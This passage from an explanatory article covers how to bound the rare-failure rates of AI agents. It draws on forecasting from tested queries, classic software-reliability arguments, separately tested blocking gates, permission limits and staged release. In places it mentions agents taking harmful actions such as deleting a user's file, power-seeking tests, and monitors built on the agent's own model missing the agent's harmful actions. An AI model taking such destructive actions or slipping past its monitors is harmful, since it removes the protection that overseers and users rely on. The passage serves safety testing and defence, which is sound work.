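The line is straight only after a transformation. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln(p) by a constant factor, where p is the probability of failure on the riskiest query. With invented figures for the tested queries:

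| Number of queries | Riskiest query's probability of failure | −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1% | 4.61 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 3.07 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 12.9% | 2.05 |

Here −ln(p) shrinks by a third at each step. The forecast assumes that this pattern continues beyond the tested queries, as it does if the extremes follow a Gumbel distribution. It also assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same source.

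Jones and colleagues tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 900 queries to forecast the worst-case risk among 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, the share within a factor of ten was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

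No extrapolation exceeded a factor of 1,000. Most of the tests measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. The tests of power-seeking used multiple-choice questions, so no agent took an action in them.

Agent developers usually have to estimate each case's failure rate by running it many times, which is a further obstacle to using the method. It needs about ten cases with a measurable rate, but a test after a successful repair may produce no failures at all, leaving no line to extend. Importance sampling could supply some of the missing small probabilities, as Angell and colleagues suggest, but the forecast would then also depend on the assumptions behind that sampling.

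### Failures nobody has met

All these methods estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already defined. Replays contain only situations the agent has already encountered, and variations on them are usually similar to the originals. An agent given a new tool for making payments can fail in ways that would not show up in replays of old episodes involving a folder of files.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how many failures the grader recognises. If it recognises only half, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300,000 apparently clean runs doubles to 2 per 100,000. As with OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4, no number of runs can put an upper limit on the rate of a kind of failure that the grader never recognises.

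Checking the state of the whole drive helps somewhat, because it catches the loss of the lease whether the agent deletes, overwrites or moves it. It still misses actions that leave the drive unchanged.

There is also no agreed standard for how varied the tests must be. Huo and colleagues report that developers rely on their own judgement for each project. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of the tests addressed requirements such as security, privacy and performance. A developer can report a very low failure rate on a large test set that leaves out the most dangerous situations.

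### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, the first failure would take over a million years to appear on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

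Extrapolating from the improvement as faults are fixed doesn't avoid this problem. In one program they examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what one should expect after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no other knowledge of the system, the probability of surviving a further time t after t₀ hours of clean running is:

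t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one, but only a 10% chance of another 9,000. Other strong evidence, such as a long record with very similar systems, would justify more confidence. The paper expresses doubt that such evidence is usually available for software.

They also warned that a fix can add a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. To trust the repaired program as much as before, a developer needs good reason to believe this hasn't happened. Retraining an AI agent's model could change its behaviour in every kind of task, so the developer can't simply add the old model's clean runs to the new model's total.

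The comparison is too pessimistic for many agents, because few need a failure rate as low as one in a billion and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They thought the main doubt would then be about the test software and whatever decides if a result is correct. After 300,000 clean runs, even a small chance that the state check is broken can matter more than the remaining statistical uncertainty.

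### Asking less of the model

Littlewood and Strigini proposed designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safety mechanisms.

An agent's developer can reduce the testing a rare failure needs by testing the agent separately from the gate that blocks its harmful actions. Suppose the agent attempts no harmful deletions in 3,000 episodes, and the gate blocks all of 3,000 test attempts. The first result supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 on how often the agent attempts a harmful deletion, and the second supports the same limit on how often the gate misses one. Multiplying the two gives a limit of one harmful deletion per million episodes.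 Supporting that limit by testing the whole system directly would take about 3 million clean episodes.

That calculation holds only if the 3,000 test attempts resemble the ones the agent will make in use. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss exactly the actions that the agent misclassifies as harmless. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The developer should therefore test the gate on real attempts by this agent wherever possible, and should not assume that the failure probabilities of two safeguards can be multiplied.

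Restricting permissions relies even less on the model's behavior. As with Replit's separate databases, the developer can test the restriction without running the model. The restriction needs testing again whenever someone changes the credentials or adds a tool, since either could give the agent another way to reach the data.

A staged release can then supply the runs that are too expensive to simulate. At a million episodes a day, giving the repaired agent to 1% of users produces 300,000 episodes from real requests in 30 days. If none fails, the company has the evidence for a limit of 1 in 100,000. If the true rate is instead 1 in 10,000, about 30 episodes will fail that month, compared with about 3,000 under a full release.

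Releasing the agent to 1% of users first works only for failures that the company will notice, and it is easier to justify when users can undo the damage. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that some systems could enter service under less strict requirements, but that this would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk. The first 1% of users bear that risk. If the company changes the model halfway through the month, the count of clean episodes has to start again.
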